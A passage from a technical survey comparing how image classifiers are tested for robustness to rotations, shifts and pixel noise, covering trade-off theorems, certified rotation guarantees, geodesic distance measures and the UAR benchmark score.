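| Trained against pixel noise | 58.3% | 33.2% | 19.4% | 6.0% |

Against the standard model, 200 gradient steps did no more damage than a single random draw. Gradient search also produced the wrong ranking. The standard model looks almost twice as robust as the noise-trained one under gradient search, but it scores lower on the grid, where both are close to zero. On MNIST the error is in the opposite direction and much larger. The noise-trained model scores slightly higher than the standard model under gradient search, at 81.2% against 79.8%, but much lower on the grid, at 1.2% against 26.0%.

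Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation angle and shift. The surface has many separate peaks, most of them low, and gradient search climbs the nearest one and stops there. On MNIST, the surface also has large flat regions where the gradient gives no direction. A model may fail at one angle, classify the image correctly a few degrees further on, and then fail again.

The loss surface for pixel noise also has many local maxima, but in earlier experiments these had similar loss values, so it hardly matters which one the search reaches. PGD can therefore be a strong attack on pixels and a very weak one on angles. Using the same algorithm in both tests does not make them equally hard, and a model can score well on rotations because the search was poor.

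The gap between the searches also affects defences. Adding random rotations and shifts to the training data raised grid accuracy from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only from 31.4% to 32.9% on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random transformations raised it to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) later added a penalty for changes in a model's output under such transformations, which cut the remaining CIFAR-10 error by a fifth.

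### A model in which noise and shifts conflict

When the grid contains only shifts, the noise-trained MNIST model has 34.1% accuracy and the standard one 89.8%, which suggests that robustness to noise and robustness to shifts might compete. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that they do in a simple artificial setting. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the "image" consists of one strong feature and d weak ones:

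x₀ ~ N(y, 1/α²)  and  x₁, …, x_d ~ N(yη, 1), with η = α/√d

N(μ, σ²) is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and α is a constant. With α = 2 and d = 200, η is about 0.14. Each weak feature then has the right sign only 56% of the time, but the sum of all 200 has the right sign about 98% of the time, as does the strong feature.

The noise attack has an L-infinity budget of 2η, or about 0.28. For a positive example, it lowers the mean of every weak feature from 0.14 to −0.14, so the weak features look exactly like those of a negative example. The mean of the strong feature falls only from 1 to 0.72, and the feature still has the right sign about 92% of the time, so a classifier can resist noise by relying on it.

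The shift attack can move the strong feature to any of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49. The weak features are interchangeable, so moving them has no effect. A classifier that ignores those 49 positions and adds up the remaining 152 weak features can resist shifts and is right about 96% of the time.

Each strategy fails against the other attack, and no classifier can combine them. After the noise attack, a positive example has a strong feature that points to "positive" and weak features that point to "negative". The shift attacker can produce nearly the same input from a negative example, whose weak features already point to "negative". With 49 positions available, the attacker can move the real strong feature in among the weak ones and replace it with a weak value that happens to be close to +1. The classifier has to give these almost identical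 inputs the same label, so it can only improve against one attack by getting worse against the other.

The theorem shows that the average of the two worst-case error rates is at least 1/2 − O(1/√N), which approaches 1/2 as N grows. For N = 49 and the values above, Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that the minimum average is about 0.425. Using a separate classifier for each attack can keep the error on each below 0.10.

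The proof assumes that the weak features are independent, normally distributed and interchangeable, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other. It also assumes that a rotation or shift only rearranges values, without blending them, and that the noise budget is exactly twice the average signal in a weak feature. Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data.

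The assumption about the budget matters most for comparing scales, because whether noise and shifts conflict in this model depends on how much of each the tester allows. With a quarter of the noise, ε = η/2, the classifier that ignores the 49 positions is still right about 81% of the time under noise and 96% under shifts. Its average error is about 0.12, so most of the conflict is gone.

### Splitting one allowance between two attacks

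The conflict is milder on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 models against noise of 4/255, against the rotations and shifts of Engstrom and colleagues, or against both. They report the average of the accuracies under the two attacks, and the accuracy when the attacker picks the more harmful one for each image.

| CIFAR-10 model trained against | Average of the two | Attacker picks the worse |
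|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 40.0% | 8.7% |
| Rotations and shifts only | 41.3% | 0.0% |
| Both, using the worse attack for each image | 72.4% | 65.7% |

If there were no conflict, one model could match both specialists, scoring about 77% in the first column and 71% in the second. The jointly trained model scores about 5 points lower in each. The ranking of the two specialists also reverses between the columns. The rotation-trained model is slightly ahead on average, but an attacker who can choose the perturbation can use noise on every image and reduce that model's accuracy to zero.

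Tramèr and Boneh then let the attacker divide one limit between the two perturbations. With a fraction β given to rotation and translation, the attacker can rotate the image by up to 30β degrees, shift it by up to 3β pixels, and add noise of up to (1 − β) · 4/255. They call this an affine attack. It lowered the accuracy of the jointly trained model from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, and that of a similar model on MNIST from 83.8% to 62.6%.

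Splitting the allowance does not always help the attacker. Against a linear classifier, a mixture of two kinds of additive noise has an effect between those of the two pure attacks, so it can't do more harm than the stronger one. Consistent with this, splitting between L-infinity and L1 noise on CIFAR-10 lowered the model's accuracy by only 3 points. The attacker can gain by combining shifts with noise, because the most harmful position for the strong feature may be only a small shift away, which leaves most of the allowance for noise.

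This attack trades rotation and translation for noise at a rate set by the two limits. Giving up the full 30 degrees and 3 pixels allows 4/255 of noise, and giving up half allows 2/255. Tramèr and Boneh took the geometric limits from the earlier work and did not match them to the noise budget by difficulty, although later researchers did this for other attacks. With a noise budget of 8/255, each degree given up would have allowed twice as much noise.

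Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, object that the split limits the attacker too much, because a person can hardly see the noise on a rotated picture. Their attacker can use the full rotation and translation and then the full noise budget, so no exchange rate between them is needed. In a setting like the one above, they prove that no linear classifier can be right more than half the time against this attacker if the noise budget is 2η and the strong feature can reach an eighth of all positions. The theorem does not cover deeper networks.

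In their CIFAR-10 experiments, two models had similar accuracy when the attacker had to choose either noise or rotation. The model trained on the worse of the two attacks had 49.9%, and the model trained on a random alternation of noise, rotations and combinations had 49.2%. When the attacker could use both at full strength, the first model fell to 14.3% and the second to 35.3%, a difference that a test allowing only one of the attacks would not have shown.

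Rowe and colleagues still have the problem of units when they plot the stability of their models. They measure the strength of a transformation by adding the angle in degrees to the two shifts in pixels, so a rotation of 10 degrees counts the same as a rotation of 4 degrees with a 3-pixel shift along each axis. The sum ranks the transformations, but nothing suggests that equal sums are equally hard for a classifier.

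### Noise against random rotations

Random rotations are closer than worst-case rotations to what a deployed classifier receives. In *Can we have it all?* (2021), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues study the trade-off between robustness to random rotations, over the full range up to 180 degrees, and robustness to worst-case pixel noise. An earlier version had the firmer title *You can't have it all*.

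Their theory again uses one strong feature and many weak ones, but here the rotation leaves the strong feature in place, like the pixel at the centre of the picture, and rearranges the weak ones. The strong feature agrees with the label with probability p. If a classifier's accuracy under noise is at least 1 − η (η is now just an error rate), its accuracy under random rotation is at most

η · p / (1 − p).

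When p is close to 1/2, the two accuracies add up to at most about 1. Kamath and colleagues conclude that both cannot be high at once, but this does not hold for every p. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has accuracy p on both tests, because the rotation doesn't move that feature and the noise is too small to flip it. With p = 0.95, it scores 95% on both, which is consistent with the theorem. The conflict is serious only if the strong feature is not very reliable.

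Kamath and colleagues trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and measured its accuracy under PGD noise of 8/255 and under random rotations of up to 180 degrees.

| Training | Noise | Random rotation | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1% | 34.0% | 92.9% |
| Random rotations | 0.0% | 83.8% | 85.0% |
| Noise | 44.9% | 33.1% | 80.1% |
| Rotations and noise together | 32.8% | 53.7% | 54.6% |
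| Rotations first, then both with increasing difficulty | 37.2% | 63.0% | 66.6% |

Noise training barely changes accuracy under rotation (34.0% to 33.1%), even though accuracy on unchanged images falls by almost 13 points. The two goals conflict when one model has to learn both. A jointly trained model is 12 points less accurate on noise and 30 points less accurate on rotation than models trained for each alone. Training for one and then the other also fails, because the second stage undoes the robustness gained in the first. Gradually raising the rotation range and the noise budget recovers some of the loss.

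Kamath and colleagues also plot curves for many training settings, and these show that rotation stability drops as the noise budget in training grows. Because the curves measure stability, they all start at 100%. This makes them easy to compare by eye but hides differences in accuracy on unchanged images.

A single combined score would require a weight for noise and a weight for rotation. With equal weights and a rotation range of 180 degrees, the rotation specialist in the table averages 41.9% and the noise specialist 39.0%. Engstrom and colleagues' noise-trained CIFAR-10 model, a different network, has 62.9% accuracy under random rotations of up to 30 degrees. If the noise specialist did as well over that range, its average would rise to about 54%, while the rotation specialist, already near its accuracy on unchanged images, would stay at about 42%. The tester's choice of range could therefore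 determine which model scores higher. When improving one kind of robustness reduces the other, it is more useful to report both scores with their limits, or the accuracy against an attacker who may use either or both.

### Guarantees in degrees

A certificate, unlike a failed attack, proves that no rotation within a given angle changes the model's answer, so certified accuracy is a lower limit on worst-case accuracy. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain certificates in degrees by adapting a method for pixel noise. The smoothed classifier rotates the picture by many random angles, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability at least p_A and every other answer at most p_B, the prediction is safe for rotations up to

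r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 30 degrees, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 38 degrees.

The proof requires that two changes in a row equal one change of the combined size. Additive noise has this property, but rotation on a pixel grid doesn't. After a rotation, most points of the old grid fall between points of the new one, so the program interpolates, computing each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old pixels, which blurs the picture.

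Rotating a picture by 10 degrees and then by −10 degrees does not restore it, because each rotation interpolates between pixels. A certificate around the rotated picture therefore need not cover the original. The same loss occurs when a single row of pixels is shifted. Shifting one white pixel on black, 0, 1, 0, half a pixel to the right gives two grey pixels, 0.5 and 0.5. Shifting back by half a pixel gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 instead of the original row.

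Fischer and colleagues bound the L2 distance between an image rotated twice and the same image rotated once by the total angle. They then make the classifier inside the procedure robust to pixel noise of that size. Their guarantee in degrees therefore depends on robustness to pixel noise with an L2 norm of up to 0.45 for MNIST and 0.55 for CIFAR-10.

In the results, which were corrected after a bug was found in the first published version, the underlying CIFAR-10 classifier has 56% accuracy. Certified accuracy is 32% at 0 degrees and 25% at 30 degrees, so most of the loss comes from the certification procedure rather than the angle. On MNIST, certified accuracy falls only from 89% to 85% over the same range. Each certificate holds with 99% confidence if the picture's interpolation error stays within the bound, which is expected for at least 99% of pictures. For ImageNet, this error was only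 sampled, so the formal guarantee covers random rotations but not a determined attacker.

These are early figures for the method, and a certified radius in degrees still has no fixed equivalent in ε.

### Limits from flight conditions

A tester can also base the limits on the conditions in which a system has to work. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, August 2026) does this for a system that estimates an aircraft's position during landing. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image, and a geometric solver computes the position from them. An estimate more than 1,000 metres off counts as a failure.

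Theau and Ducoffe associate rotations of up to 5 degrees with crosswinds and light turbulence, and 10 to 15 degrees with heavy turbulence and tight manoeuvres. They stop at 30 degrees in the main test because airliners rarely bank further. For a combined test, they allow rotations within 10 degrees and contrast factors from 0.7 to 1.4, to represent changes in light from clouds or sun glare. These limits have a practical meaning that "10% of the image size" lacks, but they do not make the rotation and contrast ranges equivalent, because the paper does not show that a 10-degree roll is as common or as harmful as a contrast factor of 1.4.

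Gradient search also fails in the combined test, where the median error levels off at around 500 metres even when the attack runs for 5 seconds per image. GeoRobust, a search that needs no gradients, pushes the median past 1,000 metres within 2 seconds. It divides the range of angles and contrasts into boxes, tests each one and keeps subdividing those that could still contain the worst case. Whether the typical image passes therefore depends on the search method and how long it runs, even with the same limits on rotation and contrast. Search time is in effect a second measure of attack strength, which a robustness curve over angles alone doesn't show.

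Theau and Ducoffe also measure how much roll the GeoRobust search must be allowed before 90% of the images fail. The required limit is around 15 degrees within about 2,600 metres of the runway and around 30 degrees at middle and long distances. These limits can be compared because the unit, the search and the definition of failure are the same at every distance. But a missed runway counts as an error of 5,000 metres, so the failures include both wrong positions and cases where no position was found.

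The search stops at 45 degrees. Theau and Ducoffe's own results give reason to doubt their description of cases that reach this limit as a zone of guaranteed robustness. The gradient attack reaches the limit at most distances, including ones where GeoRobust finds failures at much smaller angles. GeoRobust has a convergence proof, but it assumes that the detector keeps selecting the same candidate runway and that the position error changes without jumps. When the detector loses the runway, the error jumps to 5,000 metres and the proof no longer applies.

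## Measuring a geometric change by the distance between images

If a tester could express a rotation in the same units as pixel noise, they could plot both on one horizontal axis without having to decide how much noise equals one degree. Some researchers measure a rotation by the distance along a path of intermediate images, because the more obvious measure, the norm of the difference between the original and rotated images, works badly.

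### Why subtracting the images fails

A checkerboard with one-pixel squares, black at 0 and white at 1, looks the same after a one-pixel shift to the right if the pattern continues at the left edge. But every pixel has changed by 1, so the L-infinity norm of the change is 1, about 32 times the common budget of 8/255. For a 224 by 224 greyscale image, the L2 norm is 224. Both norms are the largest possible, the same as for turning an all-black image white. A second one-pixel shift brings the distance back to zero.

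Photographs are less extreme, but their pixel values also change sharply along the edges of objects. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* says that norm-based tests can miss one-pixel shifts, because a model can resist every change within a small norm limit and still fail on such a shift. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) reports that a one-pixel shift did not change viewers' judgments of which of two pictures was closer to a reference. The paper also cites Azulay and Weiss, who found that a shift of this size changed a classifier's top answer for 30% of 1,000 images.

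Large movements cause a different problem, which *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* (Nagaraj, Sankaranarayanan and Baraniuk, 2011) illustrates with a black disc on a white background. As the disc moves, the L2 distance from the original image grows until the old and new positions no longer overlap. After that, the distance stays constant however far the disc moves.

### The shortest path through transformed images

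Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, avoid the second problem by adding up small changes along the way. All the rotated and rescaled versions of a picture form a curved surface in the space of images, with one dimension for the angle and one for the scale. The straight line between two versions leaves this surface and passes through double exposures, in which both versions are faintly visible. Fawzi and Frossard measure the length of the shortest path that stays on the surface, known as the geodesic distance. The length of a path γ is

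L(γ) = ∫ ‖ d/dt I_γ(t) ‖ dt, from t = 0 to 1.

Here γ(t) is the transformation reached at time t, I_γ(t) is the image after that transformation, and the norm is L2. The integral adds up how much the image changes at each moment. A moving disc keeps adding length even after it has left its original position.

A classifier's invariance score on a picture I is the size of the smallest transformation that changes its answer, divided by the norm of the picture:

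Δ(I; f) = min d(e, τ) / ‖I‖, over all τ with f(I_τ) ≠ f(I).

In this formula, f is the classifier, e stands for no transformation, and d(e, τ) is the length of the shortest path from the original picture to the version transformed by τ. The score for a data set is the average over its pictures, and a higher score means the classifier is more robust.

To find the smallest transformation, Fawzi and Frossard lay a grid over the parameters and use the Fast Marching method, which is similar to Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm but lets paths cut across the grid instead of following its lines. The search starts at the unchanged image. At each step it takes the nearest unvisited grid point, runs the classifier on the corresponding image and stops if the label has changed. Otherwise it updates the distances to the neighbouring points.

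Because the search visits the points in order of estimated distance, the first failure should be the nearest one on the grid. But the grid is coarse, with steps of half a pixel, 9 degrees and 0.1 in scale. A classifier that fails only at 4 degrees would get too high a score. A finer grid takes more computation, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of transformation parameters.

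The scores below are for four classifiers of handwritten digits. The convolutional network has two layers of learned filters, while the scattering classifier uses fixed filters designed to tolerate small deformations.

| Classifier | Test error | Shifts | Rotation and scaling | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 8.4% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| SVM with curved boundary | 1.4% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
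| Convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Scattering classifier | 0.8% | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The last two classifiers have almost the same test error, but the scattering classifier tolerates larger shifts. The final column is the lowest for every classifier, as expected, because a search over all three transformations can still use just one of them.

The columns can be compared because they report path lengths rather than degrees or pixels. For the convolutional network, the smallest harmful combination of rotation and scaling changes the image slightly more than the smallest harmful shift. Path length measures how much the pixel values change, not how often each kind of change occurs.

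The scores are not comparable with an L2 noise budget, although both use the L2 norm. A shifted digit on a black background can differ from the original by at most √2 (about 1.41) times the norm of the picture, and reaches this limit only when the two do not overlap. The convolutional network's average score for shifts is 1.7. A score can exceed the limit because it measures the length of a path, which includes every change along the way, even those later undone.

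Training on transformed copies of the digits raised the score of the SVM with a curved boundary by around 50%, to above that of a convolutional network trained without them. On CIFAR-10, Fawzi and Frossard compared networks with one, two and three layers. Test error was 35.6% with one layer, 25.0% with two and 22.7% with three. Invariance rose with each added layer, and the third raised it strongly despite the small gain in accuracy.

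The CIFAR-10 scores are generally much lower than those for digits, which Fawzi and Frossard interpret as a sign that invariance is harder to achieve on photographs. Dividing by the norm may account for part of the gap. If a white digit that covers a fifth of a black picture is printed in black on white instead, every path length stays the same, provided that the white background continues beyond the frame. But the norm doubles, because four times as many pixels are white, so the same transformation gets half the score. Photographs rarely have backgrounds as dark as those of the digits. For pictures with an average score or lower, the version that fooled the three-layer network was hard to tell from the original, which is better evidence of fragility than the low scores.

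### Scaling up with gradients

A grid search is too slow for large networks and for transformations with many parameters. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) keeps the definition of the score, including the division by the image norm, but replaces the search with a gradient method called ManiFool. At each step, ManiFool computes the change in pixels that would most reduce the classifier's output for the current class relative to a wrong one. It then finds the small geometric transformation that comes closest to this change, applies it and repeats until the predicted class changes. It does this for each of the most likely wrong classes and keeps the smallest successful transformation.

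ManiFool estimates the size of a geometric transformation by following the direct route from no transformation to the final one in small steps and adding up the L2 distances between successive images. This is an estimate because the direct route may not be the shortest.

Kanbak and colleagues compared the two searches on 1,000 handwritten digits, measuring every transformation along the direct route.

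| Allowed transformations | ManiFool score | Manitest score | ManiFool time per image | Manitest time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.6 s | 2.7 s |
| Shifts and rotation | 1.40 | 1.33 | 3.6 s | 23.9 s |
| Shifts and scaling | 1.41 | 1.32 | 6.2 s | 34.6 s |
| All three | 1.26 | 1.25 | 3.1 s | 29.5 s |

ManiFool's scores are 1% to 9% higher than Manitest's, so it misses some of the smallest harmful transformations and makes the network look slightly more robust than it is. With three or four parameters, it is five to ten times faster. The Manitest scores here are 0.16 to 0.25 lower than those Fawzi and Frossard reported for a network with the same basic design. Differences in training, test images or step size could explain this, but small differences between scores from separate papers mean little anyway.

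With the faster search, Kanbak and colleagues tested well-known networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Deeper networks were more invariant within each family, but this did not hold across families, as ResNet-18 scored lower than VGG-16 despite having more layers. The ranking of the networks also changed somewhat when the researchers replaced the worst-case search with random transformations of a given path length.

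The last experiment by Kanbak and colleagues shows a good use for the distance. They trained a CIFAR-10 network further on transformations that ManiFool had found, and trained another copy on random transformations, each with a path length equal to the median of the ManiFool set. After one pass through the data, the invariance score rose from 1.13 to 1.78 with the ManiFool images and to 1.55 with the random ones, whereas a pass on unchanged images left it at 1.10. Since the typical transformation was equally large in both sets, the difference between the first two scores probably comes from the direction of the changes. Without a common measure of size, they would have had to match rotations, shifts, scalings and shears one by one.

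### What a path length depends on

Engstrom and colleagues, who used fixed limits in degrees and pixels in their own tests, object that the geodesic distance is harder to interpret. An engineer who knows that a camera may tilt by 10 degrees can use a test that covers 10 degrees, but cannot tell from a geodesic score of 1.5 whether the camera is safe, because the same score corresponds to different angles in different pictures.

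The checkerboard shows how large this effect can be. As the board slides sideways by one pixel, with the program interpolating between pixels, each pixel changes steadily from black to white or back. The path is then as long as the straight line, and dividing by the norm gives a score of 1.41. An invisible shift gets a score not far below the average of 1.7 needed to fool the convolutional network on digits. Path length corrects the result for a two-pixel shift, where the straight-line distance is zero but the path is twice as long as for one pixel.

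Nagaraj and colleagues also explain that for pictures with sharp edges, the L2 distance grows as the square root of a small movement, so moving the disc four times as far only doubles the L2 distance. If the movement is split into four equal steps, each step produces half the L2 distance of the whole movement, and the four steps add up to twice that distance. The total grows without limit as the steps get finer.

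On a real pixel grid, interpolation softens the edges and keeps the length finite, but the length still depends on how soft they are. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) considers a moving square of half-width r, blurred by a Gaussian of width σ. The path length per unit of movement works out as

√( 2r / (√π · σ) ).

The distance formula in the paper omits the outer square root. Reducing the blur to a quarter doubles the measured size of the same shift. Two cameras photographing the same scene, one slightly out of focus, would therefore give different sizes for the same rotation. Dividing by the image norm hardly helps, because a slight blur changes the norm of a large shape very little. The paper divides by the distance for a reference movement, so the result stays finite as the blur disappears.

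Engstrom and colleagues also doubt that ManiFool's gradient search comes close to the true worst case, because gradient search did badly in their own experiments. On digits, the gap between ManiFool and the grid search was at most 9%, which is reassuring, but Kanbak and colleagues made no such comparison on photographs.

The distance is harder to interpret, but it provides a single measure for any mixture of shifts, rotations, scalings and shears. It avoids arbitrary conversions between units, such as Rowe and colleagues' rule of adding degrees to pixels. It also requires no upper limit, since the search continues until the classifier fails. These advantages are useful for comparing classifiers on the same pictures, but fixed limits are better for deciding whether a classifier can cope with a known range of conditions.

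### Two degrees and two percent

Nagaraj and colleagues propose measuring how far the points of a picture move instead of how much the pixels change. This removes the dependence on sharpness and contrast, but one still has to choose how to summarise the movement. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes total variation, which depends on how much the movement differs between neighbouring points. Every shift then has size zero and every rotation has a positive size. If size is instead the average distance moved, a shift can be larger than a rotation.

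*Classical Versus Deep Mirror-Symmetry Scoring* (Woehrer, July 2026), a benchmark of 13 methods that score how symmetric a picture is about a given line, shows why the choice matters. Each method scored the true axis of symmetry and several wrong ones, made by shifting the true axis by 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10% of the picture's size or rotating it by the same numbers in degrees. A skill of 1 means the true axis always gets the higher score, and 0 means it does so no more often than chance.

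The best method, DeepFeat, compares features from a pretrained image network. Its skill was 0.73 for shifts of 2%, where it picked the true axis in about 86% of comparisons, but 0.52 for rotations of 2 degrees, where it did so in about 76%. Woehrer concludes that rotation is almost uniformly harder than translation "at matched nominal levels", but the levels match only in using the same number, such as 2% and 2 degrees.

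A 2% shift moves every point by 2% of the picture's width. A rotation by an angle θ moves a point at distance ρ from the centre by 2ρ sin(θ/2), which is about 0.035ρ for 2 degrees. On the edge of the largest disc that fits inside a square picture, ρ is half the width, so the point moves by 1.75% of the width. The average distance from the centre over the disc is a third of the width, so the average movement is only about 1.2%. The rotation would have to be about 3.4 degrees to match the average movement of a 2% shift.

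In this benchmark, a smaller displacement makes the task harder because the wrong axis is closer to the true one, so part of the difference between 0.73 and 0.52 comes from the choice of levels. The skills at the smallest shift, 0.5%, give a rough estimate of how much. They were at most 0.24 for any method, and a straight line from 0.24 at that shift to DeepFeat's 0.73 at 2% gives a little under 0.5 at 1.2%. By this estimate, a shift with the same average movement would also give a skill of about 0.52. DeepFeat's actual curve may lie above the line, so rotation could still be somewhat harder, but the published comparison does not establish this.

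Woehrer's finding about EROS, a method from brain imaging, does not depend on the scale. EROS had a skill of at most 0.10 at every angle, including 10 degrees, where the average movement is 5.8% of the width. It scores each row of the picture separately, so it barely detects rotation about the centre. The overall ranking of the 13 methods is also unaffected by the scale, since they were all applied to the same axes.

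### Equal signal-to-noise ratio

For additive perturbations, there is a simple way to match strengths in pixel units. Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, a paper from June 2026, define the strength of a perturbation r as

ε = √( E‖r‖² / (H · W · C) ),

where H and W are the height and width of the picture, C is the number of colour channels and E denotes the average over perturbations. This is the root-mean-square change per pixel value. Setting it to the same number for Gaussian noise, isolated black and white pixels, FGSM and other attacks is meant to give them all the same signal-to-noise ratio. The match is exact for FGSM before clipping, since every value moves by ε. It is looser for PGD, which may move some values by less.

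Attacks of the same strength can do different amounts of harm. Görnhardt and colleagues measured how well a network labelled each pixel of a street scene under attacks with strengths from 1/255 to 16/255. PGD reduced performance to as little as 2.7% of its normal level, while an attack that only tried to hide cars never reduced it below 70.1%. Since both attacks had the same nominal strength, the gap reflects their aims and methods, and a tester can reasonably say that PGD does more damage for a given amount of noise.

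The formula can be applied to a rotation by setting r to the rotated image minus the original, but the result does not measure noise. Unlike additive noise, a rotation moves the signal, so r contains the signal at both its old and new positions, and both are counted as noise.

If the disc on a white background is half as wide as a 224-pixel picture, shifting it by one pixel gives a strength of about 17/255, more than the highest level that Görnhardt and colleagues tested. Rotating the same disc about its centre gives a strength of zero at any angle, apart from small interpolation errors. A tester who fixed ε at 16/255 and chose the angle to match would barely turn a finely textured photograph but could turn a plain one a long way. The range of angles tested at a given ε on the horizontal axis would then depend mostly on how much detail each picture contained.

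## Matching attacks by how hard they are to defend against

A rotation and a noise attack that change the pixels by the same amount are not equally hard for a classifier. A tester can instead match them by difficulty, measured as the accuracy a network reaches under each attack after adversarial training against it. If training raises accuracy to 77% under a certain amount of noise and also under a certain warp of the picture, the two count as equally hard, whatever their units. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) set out rules for choosing strengths this way in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, and later work turned the rules into a score.

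### Choosing comparable ranges

Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five attacks. Three add noise with a limited L∞, L2 or L1 norm (the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes). The fourth makes limited changes to the numbers that JPEG compression uses to store a picture. The fifth, an elastic warp, gives each pixel its own displacement of up to ε pixels along each axis, then smooths the displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together.

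Their first rule is that, at the smallest strength, a network trained against the attack should do about as well as an ordinary network does on unaltered pictures. At the largest strength, the attack should cut the trained network's accuracy heavily or change the pictures enough to confuse people. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) warns that checking the pictures by eye can mislead. An attack with a large budget uses it fully only against a strong defence, so pictures made to fool an undefended network look less distorted than the budget allows.

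To show how uneven ranges of attack strength can mislead, Kang and colleagues left out the weak versions of the L1, JPEG and elastic attacks and the strong versions of the L∞ and L2 attacks. In the truncated results, the L1 attack looked stronger than the L∞, L2 and JPEG attacks, and training against other attacks seemed to give almost no protection against elastic warps. Neither result held once the missing strengths were restored, and the full results showed that training against other attacks does protect against weak warps.

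Two attacks' strength ranges can match at both ends and still differ in between, because doubling ε may make one attack much harder and another only slightly harder. Kang and colleagues therefore draw only conclusions that hold however the strength scales are stretched. For example, training against elastic warps of 4 pixels or more generally raises accuracy against strong warps and lowers it against every other attack. This finding doesn't depend on a common scale, because rescaling the strengths cannot turn a fall in accuracy into a rise.

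### A score relative to a trained defence

In August 2019 the group introduced a score called Unforeseen Attack Robustness, or UAR. The code that Kang, Sun and colleagues released with it defines a reference accuracy, ATA(A, ε), as the best accuracy that adversarially trained networks achieve against attack A at strength ε. The L∞ attack serves as the standard, with strengths that double from 1 to 32. For any other attack, the tester picks the six strengths whose reference accuracies best match those of the L∞ attack. The score of a model M, which the papers multiply by 100, is then

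UAR(A, M) = [Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)],

where Acc is the model's own accuracy under the attack. A score near 100 means that the model does about as well as a network trained for that attack.

The reference has to come from several networks trained against attacks of different strengths, because a network trained at one strength can fail at a higher one. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a network trained against noise of 0.1 on small clothing images had 72.98% accuracy at 0.1 but only 8.35% at 0.2. If that network were the only reference, noise of 0.2 would look almost impossible to resist, but a second network trained at 0.2 resisted it far better.

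The calibrated strengths and reference accuracies of three attacks on ImageNet-100, the 100-class subset, are listed below. L∞ strengths are in colour levels out of 255, elastic strengths are in pixels before smoothing, and fog strengths are settings of a program that draws fog over the picture.

| Attack | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ strength | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
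| L∞ reference accuracy | 84.6% | 82.1% | 76.2% | 66.9% | 40.1% | 12.9% |
| Elastic strength | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Elastic reference accuracy | 85.9% | 83.2% | 78.1% | 75.6% | 57.0% | 22.5% |
| Fog strength | 128 | 256 | 512 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Fog reference accuracy | 85.8% | 83.8% | 79.0% | 68.4% | 67.9% | 64.7% |

The reference accuracies average 60.5% for L∞ noise, 67.1% for elastic warps and 74.9% for fog. A model that averages 50% under each attack therefore scores about 83 against L∞ noise, 75 against warps and 67 against fog. Its score is highest against L∞ noise because the specially trained networks are least accurate there.

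The match is good at the lower levels. At each of the first three, the reference accuracies for all ten attacks in the released code lie within about 4 points of each other. At the sixth level, they range from 1.1% for one of the JPEG attacks to 64.7% for fog. The strength of the fog quadruples between the fourth and sixth levels, but the reference accuracy falls by less than 4 points. Even the heaviest fog is only about as hard to defend against as L∞ noise of 8 or 9 colour levels.

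Dividing by the reference accuracy does not fix this. Suppose a model matches the reference wherever the reference accuracy is above 60%, and gets every picture wrong at harder levels. It scores 85 against L∞ noise and 80 against warps, but 100 against fog, because the reference accuracy stays above 60% at every level of the fog test.

Reference accuracy can also be high either because training is a very good defence or because the search for harmful perturbations is poor. A poor search makes the attack look easy to defend against, so the recipe assigns it too large a strength. For elastic warps, Kang and colleagues gave the search 100 steps, twice as many as for the other attacks, and still weren't confident that it found the worst warps.

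The reference accuracies also depend on the network and the training method. A better reference network would lower every model's UAR, and by different amounts if it resisted some attacks better than others. A new model can score above 100 if it outperforms the reference. Attack strengths are not comparable between data sets. An elastic attack of strength 2 leaves the reference with 78.1% accuracy on ImageNet-100 but 45.4% on CIFAR-10, where images are only 32 pixels wide and the reference is a different network.

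### Plain averages in the 2023 revision

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced UAR but no longer uses it. A 2023 revision presents a benchmark called ImageNet-UA, whose score, UA2, is a model's average accuracy under eight attacks, including elastic warps, JPEG changes, snow and pixelation. Fog is now one of eleven extra attacks outside the score. The main results use one fixed "medium" strength for each attack, but low and high strengths are also available.

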